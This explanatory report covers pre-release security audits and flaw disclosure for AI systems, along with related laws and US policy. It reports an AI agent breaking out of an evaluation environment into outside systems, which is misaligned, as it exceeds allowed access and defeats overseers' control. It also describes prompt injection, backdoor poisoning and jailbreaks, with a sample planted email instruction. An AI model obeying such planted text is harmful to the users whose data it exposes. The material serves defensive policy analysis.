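# Security Audits Before Release and Vulnerability Disclosure for AI Systems

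## Security flaws in AI systems and two ways to find them

AI systems, like other software, contain weaknesses that let outsiders steal data, take control of the system or use it in ways its developer forbids. Governments and companies have two main ways to find these weaknesses before attackers do. The first is a security audit before release, in which auditors examine a system or its developer's practices against stated criteria and report their findings in writing. The second is a vulnerability disclosure programme, a published channel through which outsiders report problems so that the developer can fix them. Both methods come from conventional software security, and AI developers now apply them to systems that often fail in unfamiliar ways.

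Security specialists use "vulnerability" narrowly. The CVE programme, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability an identifier, counts only weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A model can misbehave without meeting that definition, for example by giving dangerous medical advice to someone who asked an innocent question. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) therefore proposed the wider term "flaw" for unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to conditions that allow a breach of an unwritten policy, so a developer cannot avoid a report by leaving its intentions vague.

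### Where an AI system can fail

A company might connect an AI assistant to its employees' email. The assistant is built around a model that a developer trained on a very large body of text. Training set the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. The developer then added safeguards, which are further training, filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse. Ordinary software carries messages to and from the model, and connected tools let it search documents or send replies. Attackers can target any of these layers.

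In a poisoning attack, someone plants malicious material where the developer will collect it as training data, and the model learns from it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a variety called a backdoor, which makes the model perform a behaviour of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a particular pattern. The bad data can be a tiny share of the total, about 0.001% according to slides by Vassilev, or roughly one item in 100,000.

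The typical risk to the weights is theft, since anyone who copies the file that holds them has the model. An attacker can also, more slowly, build an imitation by sending the model many inputs, recording the answers and training another model on them. Researchers did this to an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint, and the problem was given an entry in the CVE catalogue. Cattell and colleagues report that the remedy was to limit the information that the filter's interface gave out.

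Jailbreaks are inputs that get past a model's safeguards and make it produce output it should refuse to give. The software around the model also has ordinary bugs. For example, the CVE catalogue lists vulnerabilities in NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, libraries that much AI work depends on.

Connecting an AI assistant to tools such as email exposes it to prompt injection. For example, an outsider sends an employee an email containing the sentence "forward the latest contracts to this address". When the assistant reads the email, it may follow that instruction, because the model receives its operator's instructions and the outsider's text together. NIST's taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection. A jailbreak usually comes from the person using the system, whereas with prompt injection the user may be the victim and the attacker needs no account on the system.

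### Three questions called "security testing"

People use "security testing" for three different inquiries, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

Can someone attack the system? Testers answer this by trying jailbreaks, prompt injections and conventional hacking against the product as users will meet it.

Prompting a model reveals almost nothing about whether its developer has protected its own network and weights. An examiner has to look at who can reach the weights, how the company controls its staff's access and whether it would notice someone taking a copy. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin called it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already taking weights from US companies. That is a commentator's opinion and doesn't prove a theft, but it shows why the question matters politically.

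To assess whether a model could attack others, testers measure how well it finds and exploits vulnerabilities in other people's software. A model that resists every known jailbreak might still be dangerous in this way, because someone who stole its weights could train the refusals away. Vassilev and colleagues list this retraining as a separate attack, "fine-tuning circumvention".

National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* also distinguishes the threats AI poses from the threats to AI systems. Recent US policy mainly addresses the threats AI poses. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, the Trump administration was largely hands-off until Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that Anthropic says can exploit vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* likewise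 credits Mythos and a cyber-capable OpenAI model with changing the administration's approach.

The result was the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency designates a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, as saying that the framework should apply only to models with a meaningful jump in cyber capability.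 On that reading, the framework would not cover a model with modest hacking skills and very weak safeguards.

Government testing has a similar emphasis. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, examines models before release under voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions is a sensible way to measure what malicious users could do with a model, but it cannot show whether the safeguards on the public version work.

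The same concern shaped the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which began work in October 2026. Its head is responsible for planning responses to "SI-enabled threats", a phrase quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force had told AI labs to report rogue behaviour.

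### Why a flaw in a model differs from a bug in code

Whether AI flaws need their own disclosure rules is disputed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, treats the question as open. One view is that an AI flaw matters to security when it breaks a traditional security goal, for example by letting an attacker run code on a company's servers, and that existing rules already cover such flaws. The opposing view is that AI flaws need separate treatment because a model follows probabilistic rules it learned from data, whereas conventional software follows instructions written by programmers.

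A model flaw may appear only some of the time. Suppose a jailbreak works once in a hundred independent attempts, on average. A tester who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while an attacker who tries it 500 times is almost certain to succeed at least once. For this reason, Longpre and Appel argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that reports about a model's outputs should state how often the bad output appears.

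However, frequency alone does not determine whether a report is useful. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message has little value, and even thousands of misses may only call for new training data. A report that describes an easy, repeatable way past the filter is more useful. Reports of conventional bugs are usually easier to judge, because the attack either works on the affected version or it does not.

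A model flaw also can't be traced to a single faulty line, because the model's behaviour comes from its weights as a whole. Nobody can point to the few weights that make a jailbreak work. A programmer can often repair a software vulnerability with a small code change that other programmers can read and check. For a model flaw, Cattell and colleagues list the remedies as retraining the model, altering its architecture or redefining its purpose. Some attacks may have no known remedy. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, which researchers have worked on for over a decade with little progress.

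Repairs to a model may not last. If an attacker can remove refusals by further training, later training by the developer, or by a customer adapting the model to a new task, could plausibly weaken them by accident. A fix that passed its tests therefore needs testing again on each new version. Outsiders have trouble doing this because most consumer models run on the developer's servers, and users cannot readily see which version they are getting. Once the developer has changed the model, the person who reported the flaw may be unable to reproduce it, or to tell a real repair from a filter that blocks one wording.

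Finally, the same flaw may affect other models. A jailbreak, for example, can work on similar models from competing companies. Conventional software has this problem too, since a bug in a shared library reaches every product that includes it. But the software industry has standard product names that help an organisation check whether a given vulnerability affects it, and AI has no universally accepted equivalent. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that a vulnerability in one AI system often spreads through the supply chain to products that other firms have built on it. Someone who finds a shared flaw may have to notify each developer separately.

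*From Firewalls to Frontiers* points out that some conventional software vulnerabilities have also persisted for years without a patch. Much of AI security resembles these harder cases, in which defenders block the specific attacks they know about, make new ones more difficult and add further layers of protection.

### Audits before release and disclosure after it

An audit before release is a time-limited review that the developer, a customer, or a government orders or pays for. Some laws now require such checks. The auditor works through agreed criteria with whatever access the developer grants, which can include things outsiders don't see, such as internal records or a version of the system without safeguards.

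Three other activities often go by the same name:

- An evaluation measures what a system does under set conditions. It need not have a pass mark, and the work that CAISI does belongs here.
- Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find out what fails. It can turn up problems that nobody had written a criterion for, but a red team that finds nothing has not shown that nothing is there.
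- Certification is a formal statement, usually by an authorised body, that a product or organisation meets a standard.

An audit judges an AI system against criteria. It may draw on evaluations and red teaming, and a certifier may rely on it, but it covers only what the criteria include. Cattell and colleagues imagine a case in which an independent auditor verifies that a model is unbiased across demographic groups, and someone later discovers bias against a group the auditor never examined. The public can be misled in this way even if the auditor did the agreed work properly. An audit that covers jailbreaks but not the protection of the model's weights leaves the same kind of gap.

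A disclosure programme stays open after release, when far more people are using the system, and in ways its developer did not plan. The developer publishes rules on what outsiders may test, often with a safe harbour (a promise not to take action against researchers who follow the rules) and an embargo (the period between a private report and publication). Some programmes, known as bug bounties, pay for valid reports. Longpre and Appel sort testers by independence. A developer's own staff are first-party, contractors, including auditors the developer pays, are second-party, and researchers with no contract are third-party. Disclosure programmes are mainly for third-party testers, who choose their own targets but work without inside access.

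Cattell and colleagues argue that AI policy has relied too heavily on periodic audits and neglected to give users a way to report problems they find after deployment. Their criticism is fair, but relying only on user reports would also be a mistake, because a disclosure programme that opens on release day leaves the public exposed to the flaws that an earlier audit would have caught.

### From a found flaw to a stopped attack

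Finding a flaw, whether through an audit or a disclosure programme, does not protect anyone by itself. In *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988, divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. A chain of five links is enough to judge whether an audit or a disclosure programme reduces harm.

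| Link | Audit before release | Disclosure programme |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw found | The auditor finds it during an agreed period | An outsider finds it at any time after release |
| Flaw reported | The auditor puts it in the written finding | The outsider must locate the right channel and choose to use it |
| Flaw fixed | The developer repairs it, delays release or accepts the risk | The developer repairs it while people are using the system |
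| Fix installed | The released version includes the repair | The developer updates its servers, or users update their own copies |
| Attacker stopped | An attack that would have worked now fails | An attack that would have worked, or was already under way, now fails |

A failure at any step can waste the work before it. CERT/CC wrote in an older edition of its *CVD Guide* that "if the fix is not deployed the rest of the exercise is futile". The current edition likewise considers the goal unmet while a significant portion of vulnerable copies remains unfixed. An unfinished process can even do harm, because, as the guide warns, knowledge of a vulnerability can help attackers when the people running the affected system have no way to deal with it.

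When an AI model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can install a fix for every user at once. Conventional software has often relied on users to install fixes themselves, which has been a problem for decades. With hosted models, the difficulty is more likely to lie in developing the fix, for the reasons given above. Fixes for models whose weights anyone can download are also hard to distribute, since each holder must choose to install the new version and an attacker can keep the old one.

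The last link is the hardest to observe. It requires that an attacker wanted to use that particular flaw and had no other that would work as well. Closing one jailbreak prevents little if a reworded version succeeds the next day. A fix could prevent much more if it closed the only route into a company's stored email. Companies can easily count the reports they receive or the bounties they pay, but those figures cover only the first two links.

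## Which laws require a security check before release

China requires a security assessment before many public AI services launch. Vietnam requires a check on high-risk systems, and the European Union will do so from December 2027. The United States has no comparable statute. Its federal government tests models under voluntary agreements, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028. In June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department used export controls designed for other purposes to force two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours.

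Mandatory regimes can differ in what they check and who does the checking, so the table below covers five questions about each regime. "Security" means protecting the AI system itself, including its safeguards and weights, unless otherwise noted in the entry.

| Regime | Is it binding? | Does it apply before release? | Is the tester independent? | Does it cover security? | Can it stop a release? |
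|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily; providers may assess themselves | Partly; much of it concerns content | Yes |
| EU: high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes | Partly; the Code of Practice expects a report by release | Under the Code, yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 |
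| Vietnam: AI law | Yes | Yes, for high-risk systems | Only for systems on a government list | Partly | Yes |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Yes (New York from January 2027) | Developers must publish information, but need not pass a test | No | Partly | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | No, the audit is yearly | Yes | As far as the developer's own policies do | No |
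| US: June 2026 order and CAISI agreements | No | Yes | Yes, the government tests | Mainly the model's ability to attack others | Not formally |
| US: September 2026 Accord | No | Not tied to release | Yes, an external auditor | Yes | No |
| US: export controls, as used in June 2026 | Yes | No, Commerce acted after release | No test required | One reported jailbreak | Yes |

No regime gets a plain yes to all five questions.

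### China, the European Union and Vietnam

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company uses only internally. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator if their service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots can. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

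The measures give few testing criteria. Those come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025 and sets basic requirements for training data, model output and the provider's safeguards. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but providers preparing a filing have good reason to follow it because it describes what an adequate assessment contains. A provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside body.

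The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and much of the assessment concerns what a model says, including political content the authorities forbid. Testers mostly ask the model questions and count unacceptable answers. A chatbot could plausibly do well on such a test and still follow malicious instructions hidden in an email.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses, which it calls "high-risk", and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, as well as safety components of some regulated products. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The article mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples, so a provider that checks only for conventional bugs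 does not meet the requirement.

Article 43 sets out the conformity assessment, in which a provider shows before sale that its system meets the requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own system and paperwork. An outside body is involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products, such as medical devices, whose own laws already require one. If the provider later modifies the system substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

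These duties are the part of EU law that most resembles an audit before release, but they are not yet binding. They were due to apply from August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", and to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties cover both attacks through the product and theft of the weights. The article does not require an outside tester or official approval before release.

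A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail to the Act, and developers can use it to show that they comply. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a signatory prepares a report on each new model and normally gives it to the EU's AI Office by the time of release. The signatory must also state which kinds of attacker its security measures are meant to withstand. It must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or a genuine search for evaluators has failed. The second exception could apply often while few organisations can do these evaluations.

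The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts. Article 93 lets it require a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, but the Commission can intervene afterward if it finds a problem.

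Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law in December 2025, and the law took effect in March 2026. Like the EU's Act, it requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into use. A recognised body must certify systems that appear on a government list, while providers of other high-risk systems can assess their own. Australia's government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, including testing before deployment, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute instead.

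### What the American states require

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI, under which developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows this approach. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased model weights. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states how much outside evaluators were involved.

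A developer could truthfully report that no outsider took part and still comply. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law does not let the state block a model whose developer has disclosed a serious weakness.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, Illinois SB 315 includes the same transparency requirements as the California and New York laws and also requires third-party audits. SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously in May 2026 despite opposition from technology trade groups. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, which Transformer took as a sign that the leading developers did not expect compliance to be burdensome.

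Under SB 315, auditors will verify whether a developer follows its own safety policies, but they need not test any particular model. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require "annual independent third-party audits of frontier AI models", which could wrongly suggest that the models themselves must be tested. For example, an auditor can check whether a company ran a prompt-injection test before each release only if the company's policy promises one, however vulnerable the model is.

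A yearly schedule also works poorly because developers replace their models so quickly. A company could release a model just after one audit and withdraw it before the next, so the auditor might review the records of a model that nobody uses any more. That review can still uncover bad practices and discourage their repetition, but it comes too late to protect the model's users.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, with some legal protection for developers that chose certification. AB 1405, introduced there the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors. As introduced, neither bill required a security test of every model before release. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed SB 315, described that law to Transformer as "the next step in AI safety". Advocates are already discussing whether states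 should accredit auditors and require outside evaluations of the models themselves.

### Voluntary testing by the federal government

An early draft of the June 2 executive order would have given the government up to 90 days' access to certain models before public release. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reports that officials expected President Trump to sign it on May 21, but that he did not while the administration debated how much oversight to impose. The final order cut the period to 30 days.

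The order left the details to a framework that officials would write later. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised it in August but had not published it by September 10. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. His open questions included which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether a participating developer can share its model with foreign governments.

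The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an opinion piece relaying Axios reporting from unnamed sources, states that the framework exempts open-source models and limits how developers' own employees can use a model during the 30-day review. These second-hand claims deserve caution. If the exemption exists, it leaves out the models that most need a check before release, because nobody can recall weights once the public has downloaded them.

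The system may also not be fully voluntary in practice. In June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but the Commerce Department shut off a competitor's newest models that same month, and any company in OpenAI's position would have had that in mind.

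The administration's next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection that frontier developers should establish:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including whether it hacks into other systems
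- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems

Maggie Eastland's Bloomberg article *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026) points out that the document has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding", and that the text leaves room to turn its recommendations into law later. The support for outside auditors was a change, because administration officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do the work, many of which have ties to the effective altruism movement.

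On December 3, officials met the companies to agree on dates. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. A company can meet the December deadline without completing an audit, and can keep releasing models in the meantime.

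### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a government letter that barred it from giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity work, and Fable 5 is built on it with added safeguards meant to keep users away from the most dangerous abilities. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

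The department used its power over exports. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. This letter cited 15 CFR 744.22, a regulation on exports for military-intelligence purposes, and 50 USC 4817(b)(1), a statute on interim controls for emerging technology.

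Neither fits the case well. Harvard Law Review points out that the regulation applies to users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter also didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

A more basic difficulty is whether using a chatbot counts as an export at all. Under the export rules, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country, but only if the company actually "releases" the technology. Someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. The department said in its 2016 guidance that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

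The government could respond that users can build an imitation of a model from its outputs. Anthropic has complained that foreign competitors do this. A Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak, because people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on releases to foreigners still exclude finished programs. The essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23, but the government withdrew the directive a week later.

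Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the reasons for the directive. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, and its account can't be checked against the government's letter, which gave no specifics.

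In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. According to Anthropic, none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. The company warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would exist. The US government allowed the release and then withdrew the model because of a kind of flaw that Anthropic had predicted, and nobody had agreed beforehand what result would count as a failure.

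The way the jailbreak was reported probably made matters worse. In coordinated disclosure, the developer normally hears about a flaw first. In this case, according to Anthropic, when the order arrived the government had the report and had given the company only "verbal evidence" of the problem.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). "Approve" is an odd word here because the system's founding order, signed four weeks earlier, disclaimed any licensing requirement. In return, The Straits Times reported, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government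 on standards for future releases and inform it of malicious activity.

### Bills before Congress

Several bills would replace this improvised power with a legal process. They differ on who would test a model and what would happen if the tester found a problem or ran out of time.

The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review certain AI models before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on November 10, 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the procedure. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying a substantially modified one, the developer would give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model and could take 30 more. The developer would then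 generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

The reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Like CAISI's tests, the review would mainly measure the danger a model poses to others.

The FRONTIER Act began as a disclosure and audit bill. Its original sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace* traces it to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they had published seven weeks earlier. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent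 verification organisations.

The discussion draft would also have blocked state laws on how developers build AI models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that the ban would make it do more harm than good.

By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two more proposals had appeared. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy wrote a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which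 for the FRONTIER Act reverses the most disputed part of the original plan. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

MONITOR would require the government's approval before each advanced model's release. FRONTIER would impose no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations. SAFE would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

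SAFE also requires testing before a company deploys a model internally, which matters because some serious harm has occurred before any public release. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent using two of the company's models, one an unreleased prototype, broke out of an evaluation environment and into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI had deliberately not enabled safeguards for the evaluation. A review at public launch would have come too late. Even SAFE's rule might not have applied, unless the law counted an evaluation as deployment.

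Hashim and colleagues, who openly support tougher regulation, call SAFE the strongest of the three but identify a serious weakness. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in early 2027, regular testing would begin in the second half of 2028.

In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That would be in tension with Anthropic's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

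### Should the review be mandatory?

Gottheimer's main argument for mandatory review is that the government has abilities and information that nobody else has. He accepts that outside testing organisations can help developers, but MeriTalk reports that he thinks they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His argument is persuasive for weapons and advanced hacking, where a tester may need to know classified details to recognise a dangerous answer. It is less persuasive for ordinary prompt injection, which private researchers can test without classified information.

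A voluntary system also lets developers decide whether to take part and largely what to hand over, so those with the most to hide have the least reason to volunteer. In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government refuse contracts to large developers whose models fail a security review. According to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, the group also wanted Congress to create a permanent enforcement office. The rule would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. This would be only a partial remedy, because a developer that lost government contracts could still release the failed model to the public.

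Delay is the most obvious drawback of a mandatory review. Under Gottheimer's bill, a model could wait 60 days, and a substantial modification would restart the 60 days. The wait could even harm security. If a developer retrained a released model to close a jailbreak, and the regulations treated that as a substantial modification, users would have to keep the vulnerable version for up to two months while the NSA examined the repaired one. A sensible law would let developers release urgent fixes before they are reviewed.

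Opponents also worry about international competition. The Blaze argues that a 30-day pause gives China time to steal from American companies and overtake them. A month is short compared with the months developers spend building a model, although repeated reviews would lengthen the delay. The better answer to theft is to inspect how the developer protects its weights during the wait, but the American AI Security Act's list of dangerous capabilities does not include weight protection.

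The government may also lack the staff and methods to do the job. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests models, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press found that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The AP also reported, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by La Nación, that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

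The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. If Congress requires such audits before anyone knows how to do them well, companies will receive certificates that mean little. But a legal deadline can give governments and companies a reason to develop the methods, which they have been slow to do under a purely voluntary system.

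How an agency backlog would affect releases depends on how Congress writes the law. A backlog would delay every model in the queue, including harmless ones, under a licensing system such as MONITOR, but it would allow models to be released unexamined under the American AI Security Act. The Act would protect companies from bureaucratic delay, but it would also give them an incentive to answer the NSA's questions slowly. Congress could reduce that incentive by pausing the review period whenever the agency is waiting for information.

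Secrecy makes all these problems harder to judge, because outsiders who cannot see the rules cannot tell a justified intervention from a political one. There are good reasons to classify some test questions, since a published list of dangerous tasks could help attackers and developers who want to train their models to pass. Those reasons do not apply to the rules that decide which models need a review, how long it lasts, or what a company can do if it disagrees.

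Such suspicions arose quickly in the Fable case. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. When the suspension came, some observers said it was further punishment, Kahn reported, while others blamed Anthropic for advertising its product as dangerous. During the models' staged return, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times.

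The testing centre now also faces questions about political control. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the summary of the AP's investigation in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics quoted in La Nación fear officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

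The voluntary system already has the delay, thin staffing and secrecy that are often cited as arguments against a mandatory one. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, a small agency does much of the testing, and the public cannot read the framework. The present system lacks a deadline that binds the government, published grounds for stopping a release and a clear route of appeal. A narrow statute could provide these for the few most capable models without requiring a licence for the rest.

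## How an audit before release is carried out

AI auditing has no settled procedure. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that there are no universally accepted criteria for auditing the most capable systems, and that developers usually negotiate the terms of each outside assessment separately. However, the basic steps are familiar from conventional security reviews. The table below follows an imaginary audit of an AI assistant that will read a company's email, search its documents and send replies.

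| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and threat model | The developer's claims and a description of the system | A list of the parts, attackers and harms that the audit covers |
| Access | The scope and a confidentiality agreement | Accounts, model versions and documents for the auditor |
| Test plan | The threat model and the access granted | Attacks to try, the number of attempts and a definition of success |
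| Attack attempts | The plan and a working copy of the system | A log of every attempt, including the failures |
| Severity rating | The successful attacks | A ranked list of findings |
| Report | The findings and the developer's corrections | A written conclusion that states its limits |
| Repair | The report | A changed system, or a recorded decision to accept a risk |
| Retest | The changed system, the old attacks and some new ones | Evidence on whether each repair works |
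| Release decision | The report and the retest results | Release, delay or release with restrictions |

### Scope and threat model

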